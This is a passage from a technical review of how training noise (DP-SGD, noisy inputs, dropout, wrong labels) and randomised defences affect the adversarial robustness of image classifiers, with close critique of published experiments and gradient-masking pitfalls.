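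Tursynbek and colleagues also estimated each test image's distance to the decision boundary by dividing the gap between logits by its slope at that image. The average distance fell from 0.154 to 0.131 in $\ell_\infty$ and from 1.965 to 1.654 in $\ell_2$, so by this local estimate the margin shrank relative to the slope. They also report that the loss was up to 100 times more curved with respect to the input, but this is weaker evidence because a drop in confidence can increase this curvature without moving the boundary.

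Their CIFAR-10 results are harder to interpret. They trained only the fully connected layers, and clean accuracy fell from 81.3% to 70.1%, a gap so large that they didn't compare accuracy under attack. Estimated distances fell by about 11%. However, the reported $\ell_2$ distances are smaller than the $\ell_\infty$ distances, which is impossible, so at least one set must be wrong or mislabelled.

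More noise made the MNIST network less robust to FGSM. To isolate the effect of clipping, Tursynbek and colleagues varied the clipping length without changing the noise, and found that tighter clipping also reduced robustness. But tighter clipping shrinks the gradient relative to the noise, so this experiment doesn't separate the effect of clipping from the effect of noise.

However, with $C$ at 3 or higher, accuracy stopped falling as the FGSM budget grew, and it levelled off at a higher value for larger $C$. The researchers took this as a case in which private training improves robustness. The plateau is also a warning sign of gradient masking, since a larger budget should help an attacker.

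### Attacks that don't need gradients

Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger tested that explanation in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021). They trained a version of LeNet and a custom convolutional network on MNIST, with $\sigma$ from 0 to 3 and $C$ from 1 to 10. For each attack, they used 1,000 test images that the attacked network classified correctly, so lower clean accuracy couldn't directly lower the result.

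PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3 eventually fooled most of the networks on every image. On the custom networks with $C = 10$ and $\sigma$ of 2 or 3, the attack's success rate stopped rising after about ten steps and never reached 100%, which made these networks look robust.

Boenisch and colleagues then used the boundary attack, which needs only the predicted labels. It starts from an image the network misclassifies and moves towards the original, staying on the wrong side of the decision boundary. They also ran the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses gradients of the logits to look for the smallest successful perturbation. The table gives the boundary attack's success rate within an $\ell_2$ budget of 1, and the perturbation length they report for 100% success with the Carlini–Wagner attack.

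| Training | LeNet: boundary attack (%) | LeNet: Carlini–Wagner length | Custom: boundary attack (%) | Custom: Carlini–Wagner length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 27.5 | 1.21 | 19.1 | 1.20 |
| σ = 0, C = 1 | 38.0 | 1.11 | 19.5 | 1.41 |
| σ = 1.3, C = 1 | 38.5 | 1.06 | 21.6 | 1.37 |
| σ = 3, C = 1 | 40.9 | 1.01 | 26.0 | 1.24 |
| σ = 0, C = 10 | 41.2 | 1.12 | 17.0 | 1.38 |
| σ = 1.3, C = 10 | 57.2 | 0.83 | 86.9 | 0.45 |
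| σ = 2, C = 10 | 65.2 | 0.63 | 98.3 | 0.29 |
| σ = 3, C = 10 | 91.5 | 0.15 | 93.6 | 0.50 |

The two custom networks had resisted PGD because of gradient masking, and they were among the easiest to fool with other attacks. The boundary attack succeeded on 98.3% of images for one and 93.6% for the other, compared with 19.1% for the ordinary network. Adversarial examples made on other networks also worked especially well on them.

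Masking also made the Carlini–Wagner attack unreliable on three further networks. Under this attack, the custom network trained with $\sigma = 2$ and $C = 7$ for 20 epochs seemed to require a perturbation of length 1.82, 50% longer than the ordinary network did, and some of the resulting images were completely black. Yet the boundary attack made it misclassify 82.7% of images with a perturbation no longer than 1. The Carlini–Wagner loss leaves out the softmax, so saturated confidence can't fully explain the attack's failure. Boenisch and colleagues found that most gradients inside these networks were exactly zero and that the rest were extremely large.

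Another masked network, with $\sigma = 2$ and $C = 5$, had a boundary attack success rate of 95.3%. This increase, from 19% to 95%, concerns adversarial examples, but Cresswell cites it as a rise in the success of membership inference, which means working out whether a record was in the training data.

Clipping without noise (the rows with $\sigma = 0$) had no consistent effect. On LeNet, clipping raised the boundary attack's success at a budget of 1 from 27.5% to about 40%, but slightly lowered it at a budget of 2. On the custom network, clipping made almost no difference at a budget of 1 and reduced success at a budget of 2 from 83.2% to between 65% and 72%. Boenisch and colleagues don't report how much results vary between training runs, so some of these differences may be chance.

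Noise had a much clearer effect, especially at $C = 10$. The standard deviation of the noise is $\sigma C$, so raising $C$ from 1 to 10 makes the noise ten times larger. If most gradients are already shorter than $C$, raising $C$ further adds noise without preserving more of the gradient.

### Private classifiers that were more robust

Bu and Zhang (2022) came to a different conclusion in *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models*. Their main experiments used SimCLRv2, a network that another group had trained on unlabelled ImageNet pictures. They trained only a final linear layer on its fixed features to classify CIFAR-10, with a privacy budget of 2. The next table shows how accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 2/255, changed with the learning rate. The private runs scaled every sample's gradient to the same length, so a given learning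 rate doesn't give the same step size in private and non-private training.

| Learning rate | Private, clean (%) | Private, attacked (%) | Ordinary, clean (%) | Ordinary, attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/256 | 84.4 | 75.5 | – | – |
| 1/64 | 89.5 | 81.0 | – | – |
| 1/16 | 91.8 | 78.9 | 94.3 | 79.6 |
| 1/8 | 92.5 | 72.8 | 94.4 | 74.2 |
| 1/4 | 92.5 | 58.3 | 94.5 | 66.2 |
| 1/2 | 92.7 | 27.0 | 94.6 | 55.9 |
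| 2 | – | – | 94.2 | 41.8 |

Private training has much lower robust accuracy than non-private training (27.0% compared with 55.9%) when the learning rate is chosen by clean accuracy, but slightly higher robust accuracy (81.0% compared with 79.6%) when it is chosen by robust accuracy. The private classifier's clean accuracy differs by only about three points between the two choices.

Bu and Zhang chose the settings with the best robust accuracy at an attack budget of 2/255, where private and ordinary training were nearly equal. At 4/255, those settings gave robust accuracies of 68.9% for private training and 53.6% for ordinary training. The ordinary classifier might have done better at 4/255 with a lower learning rate.

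Gradient masking is a less likely explanation here than on MNIST, because the noise affected only the last layer. FGSM was slightly weaker than PGD, as expected, and Auto-PGD gave the same 68.9%. But all the attacks used gradients, so a boundary attack would have been a better check.

Bu and Zhang also found more robust private models when they trained a small convolutional network from scratch, rather than a linear classifier, on FashionMNIST. Under Auto-PGD at 4/255, the ordinary network had 53.4% accuracy and the private ones had 67.1% to 73.7%, although the private networks had lower clean accuracy. A gradient-free test is more necessary here than for the CIFAR-10 result because noise affected every layer. On MNIST at 16/255, the private network was less accurate than the ordinary one at a privacy budget of 2 (78% against about 82%) but more accurate at a budget of 8 (86%). On CelebA,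 a set of face photographs, they trained every layer of a pretrained ResNet-18, and both the private and ordinary versions had about 1% accuracy at only 2/255.

### Why the results disagree

Bu and Zhang recommend a small clipping length with a large learning rate. If $C$ is so small that clipping shortens nearly every gradient to length $C$, only the product of $C$ and the learning rate matters, because it multiplies both the gradient and the noise. This product was 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 in the settings with the best clean accuracy and about 0.03 in the robust settings for privacy budgets of 4 and 8. The robust settings therefore added about one-thirteenth as much noise to the weights at each step. Boenisch and colleagues made a similar change when they lowered $C$ from 10 to 1, and their networks also became much harder to fool.

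Shorter steps improve robustness even without noise. In ordinary training of the linear layer, robust accuracy fell from 79.6% to 41.8% as the learning rate rose. Larger steps take the classifier further in a fixed number of epochs, and it probably starts to rely on more fragile features. Linear stability theory predicts the opposite, that large learning rates lead to smoother functions, but it assumes squared loss and a network whose first layer can change, and neither holds here.

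Other results from Bu and Zhang come closer to isolating noise. They trained private CIFAR-10 classifiers with the same clipping length, learning rate and batch size for three privacy budgets. The results at 4/255 under Auto-PGD were:

| Privacy budget | Noise | Clean accuracy (%) | Attacked accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | most | 92.7 | 0.03 |
| 4 | less | 93.5 | 9.1 |
| 8 | least | 93.7 | 28.1 |

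Ordinary training with a tenth of the learning rate gave 16.0%. With clipping held fixed, more noise greatly reduced robustness but barely changed clean accuracy. The order was the same on FashionMNIST, with smaller differences. Noise is therefore unlikely to explain why some private classifiers beat ordinary ones.

Bu and Zhang credit clipping instead. They analyse a linear classifier for two classes of Gaussian inputs, one more spread out than the other. Every weight is fixed at 1, and training adjusts only the constant term. Without clipping, the spread-out class has larger gradients and pushes the constant towards the value with the best clean accuracy. Clipping weakens this push, which can leave the constant closer to the best value under attack. In a simulation with a privacy budget of 15, training ended near the best constant for $\ell_\infty$ attacks of size 0.075.

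That argument has limited relevance to neural networks. With fixed weights, the slope can't change, so moving the boundary away from one class moves it towards the other. The proof also requires clipping to give every gradient the same size. The gradients from two equally large classes then cancel out at every value of the constant, so training could stop at a robust value, but nothing pushes it towards one.

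### A bound that grows with training time

*Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (Xu and Chen, March 2026) presents a theory in which the noise added for privacy itself affects robustness. The theory covers a two-class problem where each input has two patches, one containing a feature that identifies the class and the other containing random noise. Each class has a common feature and a rare one, and all the features are orthogonal. The network has one layer of ReLU filters, $m$ for each class, and a fixed output layer that averages them.

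The theorem also assumes that features are much stronger than both the noise in the data and the noise in the gradient, that each batch contains at least a fixed fraction of the training set, and that the learning rate is small. The loss on every input must stay above some positive constant, which excludes networks with almost perfect confidence.

Under these conditions, with high probability, the adversarial test loss after $T$ steps is at most a bound on the ordinary test loss plus a term of order

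$$\left[\frac{TC}{m} + \frac{\sqrt{Td}}{m}\,\sigma_n + \sqrt d\,\sigma_0\right] \epsilon\, d^{\,1-1/p}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of values in a patch, $\sigma_n$ is the standard deviation of the noise in the averaged gradient, $\sigma_0$ is that of the initial weights, and $\epsilon$ is the attacker's budget in the $\ell_p$ norm. The square root appears because the noise is independent at each step, so the total noise in a weight is 10 times that of one step after 100 steps and 20 times after 400. Clipped gradients, however, could all point the same way, so their total can grow in proportion to $T$.

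The square-root rate assumes that $\sigma_n$ stays fixed. As Xu and Chen note, a fixed privacy budget requires $\sigma_n^2$ to grow in proportion to the planned number of steps. The noise term then also grows in proportion to $T$.

This is an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that longer training or more noise makes a network more vulnerable. The real loss could stay flat or fall while the bound rises. The first term grows even without noise. The bound also limits only how far a perturbation can move the logits, while the distance to an error depends on how far they move relative to the margin.

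The experiments give only partial support. On synthetic data with 450 training samples, the loss under PGD rose with the noise for some groups of inputs. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, Xu and Chen fixed the privacy budget at 3 and made the object in each image smaller by padding the image and shrinking it back to its original size. As padding rose from 0% to 75%, clean accuracy on MNIST fell from 97% to 86%, and accuracy under PGD at 4/255 fell from 95% to 1%. They attribute this to the feature becoming weaker relative to the noise. But the table has no ordinary networks for comparison, and shrinking a digit could make any network easier to attack, because fewer pixels identify the digit and more are background.

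### What carries over to backdrop

In a simple model, DP-SGD's noise does cause real vulnerability. In the earlier linear regression example, 3,071 unused weights kept their random initial values, which let an attacker shift the output by about 1.5. DP-SGD adds noise to those weights at every step, and no training sample gives a gradient that would push them back. With the learning rate, noise and training length that Tursynbek and colleagues used on MNIST, the possible shift grows to about 2.6.

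Backdrop would leave the shift at 1.5, because it adds noise only in directions where patch gradients differ, whereas DP-SGD adds it in every direction. The harm from DP-SGD's noise is therefore weak evidence that backdrop is harmful.

Research on training dynamics also suggests that data-dependent noise and plain added noise aren't interchangeable. Hussain and Fang (2025), in *Optimizer Dynamics at the Edge of Stability with Differential Privacy*, describe 2024 work by Andreyev and Beneventano, who found that the stability behaviour of mini-batch SGD depends on noise from differences between batches, and that adding plain noise to full-batch gradient descent does not reproduce it.

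Hussain and Fang trained a fully connected network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and tracked the sharpness of the training loss. Private training usually ended at flatter solutions than ordinary training, particularly with small learning rates, but they suspect that slow convergence partly explains this and that sharpness might rise with longer training. They didn't test the networks with adversarial attacks. If the same flattening occurred in the MNIST experiments, it didn't prevent noise from making those networks easier to fool.

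The evidence on masking is more relevant to backdrop. DP-SGD adds noise only during training, yet some of the trained networks had gradients that misled both PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack. Backdrop's noise is milder in important ways and may never have this effect, but an evaluation using only gradient-based attacks couldn't rule it out.

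## Experiments with noisy inputs, activations and labels during training

Mini-batch sampling, backdrop and DP-SGD add noise to the weight updates. Noise in the forward pass or the labels changes the training loss, so it can directly favour smoother functions. The methods in this section use noise only during training, unlike defences that remain random at prediction time.

### Why noisy inputs favour gentle slopes

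The simplest method adds fresh Gaussian noise $\xi$, with standard deviation σ for every pixel value, each time the network sees an image. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise Is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out the effect on squared loss. If the noise is small, the output changes by about $\xi^\top \nabla_x f + \frac{1}{2}\xi^\top H \xi$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the input. Averaging the loss over the noise gives, up to terms of order $\sigma^2$,

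$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x+\xi)-y)^2\right] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}(f(x)-y)^2 + \tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\|\nabla_x f(x)\|_2^2 + \tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\,(f(x)-y)\,\mathrm{tr}\,H.$$

The last term disappears when the network fits its target, leaving the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the squared length of the input gradient.

With cross-entropy, noise also prevents the model from easily lowering the loss by enlarging the logits. For example, a two-class linear model with weights (3, 4) has a margin of 5 on the input (1, 0.5), which lies at a distance of 1 from the boundary. Noise with σ = 0.5 gives the margin a standard deviation of 2.5, so the model misclassifies 2.3% of the noisy copies. Multiplying the weights by 4 raises the margin to 20 and its standard deviation to 10, so the error rate is still 2.3%. This rescaling cuts the loss on the clean input from 0.007 to almost zero, but it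 raises the average loss on the noisy copies from about 0.07 to 0.09 because the errors become more confident. To misclassify fewer noisy copies, the model has to increase its margin relative to its slope, which also increases the distance to the boundary.

Input noise also affects weights that ordinary training leaves unchanged. In the earlier regression example, 3,071 unused weights let an attacker shift the output by about 1.5. Noise makes the corresponding inputs nonzero, so training shrinks those weights. If the batches are large enough for the noise to average out, each step multiplies the unused weights by $1 - \eta\sigma^2$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the possible shift falls to about 0.55 after 1,000 steps.

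Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, report a similar result for networks trained on a controlled visual task, under conditions that approximate unlimited training data. When they restricted the attacker to the data manifold, roughly the set of images the task can produce, adversarial errors fell by 90%. Training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect. The remaining errors were mostly close to the true class boundary, on images that people would also find difficult. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so noise probably reduces adversarial errors less there.

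### Why random noise rarely finds the harmful direction

If the decision boundary near an image is a flat plane, only the component of a perturbation perpendicular to the plane can move the image closer to it. Gaussian noise in $n$ dimensions has a total length of about $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, but its component in any one direction has a standard deviation of only $\sigma$. For a CIFAR-10 image, $\sqrt{n}$ is about 55, so the perpendicular component is typically only about 1/55 of the noise's length, whereas an attacker can point the entire perturbation at the boundary.

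Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use this geometry to convert an error rate in noise into a distance. If a fraction $\mu$ of the noisy copies cross a flat boundary, then

$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 puts the nearest error at a distance of 0.23. The noisy copies themselves lie about 5.54 away on CIFAR-10, 24 times as far. In three dimensions they would lie only 0.17 away.

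The formula also explains why handling noise better adds little distance. Reducing the error rate at σ = 0.1 from 1% to one in a million only doubles the distance, to 0.48. A distance of 1 would require an error rate of about 10⁻²³, far too low to measure by sampling. Training with more noise can move the boundary further away, but makes the images harder to recognise.

Neural networks don't have flat decision boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested the flat-boundary prediction on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level at which a network made errors 1% of the time, then used PGD to estimate the distance to the nearest error. For most images, this distance was close to the prediction, both in ordinary networks and in networks trained with noise. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors further away than predicted. An unusually twisted boundary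 is therefore not needed to explain the usual distances to adversarial examples.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, prove a related bound. If a perturbation is drawn uniformly from a ball of radius $r \ge d$, the probability that it crosses a flat boundary at distance $d$ is at most

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{d^2}{r^2}\right)^{n/2}.$$

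For CIFAR-10, this is about 3 × 10⁻²⁸ when the ball's radius is five times the distance to the boundary, and 10⁻⁷ when it is ten times that distance.

They tested this on small convolutional networks, each trained to separate two classes, and on two pretrained ImageNet networks. Their attack computed one input gradient and moved the image in that direction until the prediction changed, up to an $\ell_2$ length of 5. For each image where this worked, they tried 2,000 random perturbations, with lengths up to a fixed multiple of the successful attack's length. The last three columns of the table show how often at least one of the 2,000 succeeded. The first three rows are medians over several pairs of classes.

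| Test data | Values per image | Attack succeeds (%) | Random, 2 times as long (%) | Random, 5 times (%) | Random, 10 times (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 90.0 | 0.17 | 2.6 | 40.6 |
| FashionMNIST | 784 | 53.0 | 0.09 | 13.4 | 57.4 |
| German traffic signs | 2,700 | 77.0 | 0.36 | 5.1 | 36.1 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 150,528 | 94.2 | – | – | 2.5 |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 150,528 | 97.1 | – | – | 1.4 |

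Random perturbations were least effective on ImageNet, which has by far the most values per image. But they worked much more often than the bound seems to allow. If the boundary were flat and at the distance the attack found, 2,000 random perturbations ten times as long should almost never succeed on CIFAR-10, but at least one did on 40.6% of the attackable images. This could be because the weak attack overestimated the distance to the nearest error. If the true distance were half as large, about 0.3% of the random perturbations would cross the boundary, so a set of 2,000 would nearly always include one that did. Curved boundaries could also contribute.

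### Training on noisy images

Ford and colleagues trained a Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10 and an Inception v3 on ImageNet, adding Gaussian noise to the images. Every time they used an image, they drew a new noise level at random between zero and a maximum. They attacked the trained networks with 100 steps of PGD, without adding noise. Noise training moderately improved robustness, but on CIFAR-10 it helped less than adversarial training. They report robust accuracy only in plots.

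Part of the problem is that resistance to noise doesn't generalise well to new images. A CIFAR-10 network trained with noise at σ = 0.15 correctly classified 99.9% of noisy training images but only 77.5% of noisy test images. The ordinary network had 95% accuracy on clean test images. Noise training can also make a network worse at handling other changes to images. With the most severe loss of contrast, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 85.7% for the ordinary network, 55.3% after adversarial training and 18.0% after training with noise levels up to 0.4.

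Sutton and colleagues came to a more negative conclusion. During training, they added uniform noise to every pixel value, which originally ranged from 0 to 1. The next table shows their test results, averaged over nine pairs of CIFAR-10 classes.

| Training noise | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack succeeds (%) | Average length of successful attack ($\ell_2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3 | 90.0 | 0.91 |
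| Up to ±0.1 | 92.3 | 94.2 | 0.51 |
| Up to ±0.5 | 88.6 | 93.3 | 0.82 |
| Up to ±1.0 | 84.1 | 90.2 | 1.01 |

The lowest noise level seems to have made the networks easier to fool. The highest noise level raised the average attack length slightly above its original value, but clean accuracy fell by nine points. Even that small gain may not be real. Sutton and colleagues point out that the less accurate networks misclassify many of the images closest to the boundary before any attack, which removes those images from the average.

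The apparent harm from mild noise is also uncertain, because gradient masking may have made the ordinary networks look more robust than they were. The attack used the gradient of a squared loss through a sigmoid, and that gradient rounds to zero when the network is confident enough. Training with noise discourages such confidence, so it could have made the attack work better without moving the decision boundary. Sutton and colleagues didn't run an attack that would settle this.

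The two studies also used different training noise. Ford and colleagues varied the noise level down to zero, so their training data included nearly clean images. In the other study, the noise had almost the same total length every time, because random variation averages out over 3,072 values. All of its training images therefore looked different from the clean test images. Ford and colleagues also used a much stronger attack, so their study is better evidence about noise training done well.

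### Accuracy in noise as a check for masking

If the decision boundary is nearly flat, a network whose errors really lie further from its inputs should also make fewer errors in Gaussian noise. Ford and colleagues used this to check several published ImageNet defences, including JPEG compression, bit-depth reduction and random resizing, whose apparent robustness other researchers had already traced to gradient masking. None improved accuracy in noise. The check doesn't use gradients, so masking can't distort its results as it does PGD's.

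The check can also wrongly suggest masking. The adversarially trained MNIST network that Madry and colleagues released resists small $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, apparently by learning to threshold the pixels. But under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. The formula doesn't apply to the adversarially trained network because its decision boundary is far from flat.

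Measuring accuracy on noisy images would be an easy first check for a network trained with backdrop. It is less informative for a network trained on noisy images, which has already learned to classify them.

### Noise in the first layer

In *May the Noise be with you*, Arous, López-Lopera and colleagues (2023) tried to replace adversarial examples in training with noise inside the network. Their method adds Gaussian noise to the first layer's output before its activation function.

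1. It computes the first layer's output and treats it as the mean of a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. It approximates how later layers change the mean and variance, instead of drawing random samples.
3. It updates the weights to lower a loss that depends on the resulting distribution.
4. After training, it removes the noise and predicts with the means alone.

With $K$ classes, true class $t$, noisy outputs $Y_i$ and means $\bar Y_i$, the loss is

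$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(y_i - \bar Y_i)^2 - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i\neq t} P(Y_t > Y_i).$$

The first part pushes the means towards 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The second part rewards outputs in which the true class stays ahead despite the noise.

Arous and colleagues found that networks trained with more noise on MNIST and CIFAR-10 kept more of their accuracy under PGD, though they show these results only as plots. They also tested FGSM but report no transfer, black-box or AutoAttack results, so their experiments don't rule out gradient masking.

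The training loss is a reason to try a different attack. A network that fits the targets perfectly outputs 1 for the true class and 0 for the other nine. If the attack applies a softmax to these outputs, the true class gets a probability of only 0.23 and the other classes share the rest equally. PGD with cross-entropy could then fail by pushing towards all the wrong classes at once, as it may on networks trained with heavily smoothed labels. The paper doesn't state which loss the attack used. Targeted attacks or the Carlini–Wagner loss would test for this problem.

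The method also lets the network reduce the effect of the noise without becoming smoother. A ReLU network can scale up the first layer's weights and biases and scale down the next layer's weights to match, which weakens the noise but leaves the noiseless predictions unchanged. This doesn't work for noise added to the image, because the first layer amplifies that noise along with the image. In the forward equations, the output variance depends only on σ, but the gradient formula treats it as depending on the later weights. If the forward equations are correct, the second part of the loss rewards larger margins regardless of how the slope changes.

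Arous and colleagues conclude that robustness came without a loss of clean accuracy, but in their MNIST results accuracy falls as the noise increases, much as it does in adversarial training with larger budgets.

### Dropout

Among methods that act on the forward pass, dropout is the most similar to backdrop. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote in 2014 that dropout doesn't significantly reduce vulnerability to adversarial examples. Sutton and colleagues used dropout at a rate of 0.4 on the convolutional layers of all the small networks they trained, and their simple attack still succeeded on about 90% of CIFAR-10 images. So dropout doesn't prevent adversarial examples, but these results don't show whether it moves them closer to the original images or further away. Testing that would require running a strong attack, with dropout switched off, on networks that differ only in whether they were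 trained with dropout.

Theory doesn't settle the sign either. If a linear model drops each input with probability $p$ and multiplies the others by $1/(1-p)$, the average squared loss gains the penalty

$$\frac{p}{2(1-p)}\sum_i w_i^2 x_i^2.$$

The dropout penalty discourages large weights on bright pixels more than on dim ones. In the earlier two-pixel example, where the first pixel is always three times as bright as the second, gradient descent found the weights (3, 1), which let an attacker shift the output by 0.4. Among the weights that fit the data perfectly, the dropout penalty is smallest at (5/3, 5), which lets the same attacker shift the output by 0.67. Gaussian noise penalises both weights equally and favours (3, 1). Dropout also puts no penalty on a pixel that is always zero, so it wouldn't shrink the unused weights.

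Dropout makes this linear model more fragile because the pixels differ in brightness. If they were equally bright, dropout would favour equal weights, as Gaussian noise does. Most networks apply dropout to hidden features instead of pixels, so its effect could depend on the layer and the data.

### Wrong labels

A wrong label can create an adversarial example even when it hardly affects test accuracy. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) studied this in *How Benign is Benign Overfitting?* Benign overfitting refers to the finding that networks can fit every training label, including wrong ones, and still classify new data well.

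As a two-dimensional example, suppose the inputs are points spread evenly over a unit square. Points in the left half belong to class A and points in the right half to class B. The training set has 10,000 points, and 1% of them, chosen at random, have the wrong label. A classifier that gives each new point the label of its nearest training point creates a small island of the wrong class around each mislabelled point. The 100 islands cover about 1% of the square, so test accuracy stays close to 99%.

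An attack can succeed from any point close enough to an island. With correct labels, an $\ell_2$ perturbation of up to 0.1 can fool the classifier on the 20% of points that lie within 0.1 of the line between the classes. With 1% wrong labels, the same perturbation size is enough for about 95% of points. Islands can therefore reduce robust accuracy far more than test accuracy if they cover little area but lie close to most points.

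Sanyal and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Consider a ball of radius $\rho$ that contains a fraction $q$ of the data, all from one class. If each label is wrong with probability $\eta$, the probability that none of $N$ training samples is a mislabelled point in this ball is

$$(1 - \eta q)^N \le e^{-\eta q N}.$$

If the ball contains a mislabelled training point and the classifier fits the wrong label, an attacker with a budget of $2\rho$ can reach that point from anywhere in the ball, however the classifier was trained.

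The argument is strongest when the training data are dense. If 1% of labels are wrong and a ball contains 0.1% of the data, there is almost no chance that the ball has no mislabelled point with a million samples, but about a 61% chance with 50,000. Natural images are usually much further apart than a typical perturbation budget, so the theorem alone doesn't explain why small perturbations fool CIFAR-10 networks. A network could fit a wrong label within a region too small for perturbations of other images to reach.

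Sanyal and colleagues also provide experimental evidence that label noise increases vulnerability. They found mislabelled images in the standard MNIST and CIFAR datasets, and adversarially trained networks failed to fit some of them. Removing wrong labels wasn't enough to make networks robust, so label noise is only one cause.

The harm comes from labels that stay wrong throughout training. If the training code instead flipped each label at random every time it used a sample, the network would see the correct label most of the time. With two classes, the average loss would be

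$$-(1-\eta)\log p_y - \eta\log(1-p_y),$$

which is exactly the loss with smoothed labels. This kind of label noise therefore limits confidence but gives the network no reason to build islands.

Of these kinds of noise, Gaussian noise on the inputs has the best evidence of a benefit, although the gain under a strong attack was only moderate. The apparent gain from first-layer noise still needs to be confirmed with stronger attacks, and it is unclear whether dropout helps or harms. Persistent wrong labels do harm if the network memorises them. This has been proved for dense data, but the evidence for ordinary image datasets is weaker. The benefit of input noise is poor evidence that backdrop would help, because it comes from a penalty on steep slopes that backdrop doesn't add to the loss.

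## Re-evaluations of models that stay random at prediction

Some defences keep the noise on after training, so the same image can get a different prediction each time. Researchers have repeatedly reported high robust accuracy for such networks, but better attacks later removed most of it. In many cases, the original attack had handled the randomness badly. A network trained with backdrop has no randomness at prediction, so this kind of error mostly can't affect its evaluation.

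### A gradient from one draw, a prediction from another

A random network draws new noise for every forward pass. The attacker computes an input gradient with one set of draws, and the network classifies the attacked image with another. Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, work out when an attack fails for this reason. They start with networks whose logits are linear in the input. For each rival class, let $m$ be the logit margin under the draws that make the prediction, let $g$ be the gradient of that margin with respect to the input, and let $\alpha$ be the angle between the perturbation $\delta$ and $-g$. The prediction survives if and only if every rival class satisfies

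$$\|\delta\|_2 < \frac{m}{\|g\|_2 \cos\alpha} \quad \text{or} \quad \cos\alpha \le 0.$$

The angle $\alpha$ comes from randomness. Without randomness, an attacker who follows the margin has $\alpha = 0$, so the right-hand side is the margin divided by the slope, as before.

The earlier two-class linear model with weights (3, 4) has a margin of 5 at the input (1, 0.5), which is at a distance of 1 from the boundary. Suppose each prediction instead uses weights of either (7, 1) or (−1, 7), with equal probability, and the defender averages so many predictions that the result matches the average weights, (3, 4). An attacker who uses a single draw moves 45 degrees away from the best direction, whichever draw it is. The cosine of that angle is 0.71, so the attack needs a perturbation of length 1/0.71 = 1.41 and fails with a budget of 1.2. An attacker who averages the gradient over many draws recovers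 the direction (3, 4) and succeeds with the same budget, because the boundary of the averaged model is still at a distance of 1.

Athalye and his co-authors call this averaging Expectation over Transformation. For a network $f$ that applies a random transformation $t$ to its input, it relies on the identity

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t[f(t(x))] = \mathbb{E}_t[\nabla_x f(t(x))],$$

and estimates the right-hand side from a sample of draws at each step. Their cleanest example is a defence that randomly resizes and pads each image. Its developers' strongest attack left an Inception v3 with 32.8% accuracy on images it had originally classified correctly, but that attack used a small, fixed set of resizing patterns. As *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reports, the attack had overfitted to those patterns. Sampling from all the possible patterns reduced accuracy to 0.0% at an $\ell_\infty$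 budget of 0.031, even when an attack counted as successful only if the network was wrong ten times out of ten.

A network trained with backdrop is deterministic at prediction, so the failure of random defences is no reason to expect a robustness gain from backdrop to be false. That failure also isn't evidence about whether training noise moves the decision boundary.

### More draws for the attacker, more draws for the prediction

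Extra draws make the attacker's gradient less noisy, which reduces the angle. Däubener and Fischer tested this on FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 with networks that had random weights, noisy inputs or active dropout. Accuracy under attack fell as the attacker used more draws.

Extra draws at prediction also reduce the angle, but they don't help the attacker on average, because they shorten the gradient $g$ and the two effects cancel. Suppose the attacker in the example uses one draw. If the prediction also uses one draw, $g$ has length 7.07 and the cosine is either 1 or 0, averaging 0.5. If the prediction averages many draws, $g$ has length 5 and the cosine is 0.71. In both cases, the margin falls by an average of 3.54 per unit of distance.

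The experimental results are mostly consistent with this. For a CIFAR-10 network with a dropout rate of 0.6, accuracy under a one-step attack was 47.2% with one draw at prediction and 47.0% with 100. The largest change was in a FashionMNIST network with random weights, whose accuracy under attack rose from 44.7% to 48.0%, but its clean accuracy also rose, from 79.2% to 85.7%.

Däubener and Fischer argue that an attacker can't fully undo the effect of randomness, because noise at prediction keeps the angle above zero even if the attacker averages over infinitely many draws. In the linear case, however, the noise doesn't reduce the average damage, though it can make individual predictions vary around that average. An attacker who moves against (3, 4) lowers the margin by 5 per unit of distance on average, the same as in a fixed network with those weights.

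They also derive a guarantee for curved networks by adding a curvature term to the denominator. In their test, this guarantee covered almost no images at larger perturbations because the limit on curvature was too loose. The linear condition closely matched the measured accuracy for small perturbations.

### Stochastic activation pruning

In *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (2018), Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues proposed a form of dropout for trained networks. At each layer, the method picks units at random, with replacement, in proportion to the size of their activations. It sets the units it never picked to zero and scales up the others. If a layer has 1,000 units and the method makes 1,000 picks, an activation of average size is kept 63% of the time and one three times as large is kept 95% of the time. The defender then averages the predictions from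 many forward passes.

Athalye and his co-authors attacked this defence by averaging the gradient over ten draws per step. They reported that accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 9% at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. The result became a standard example of defeating a random defence by averaging, but their version of the defence contained a mistake.

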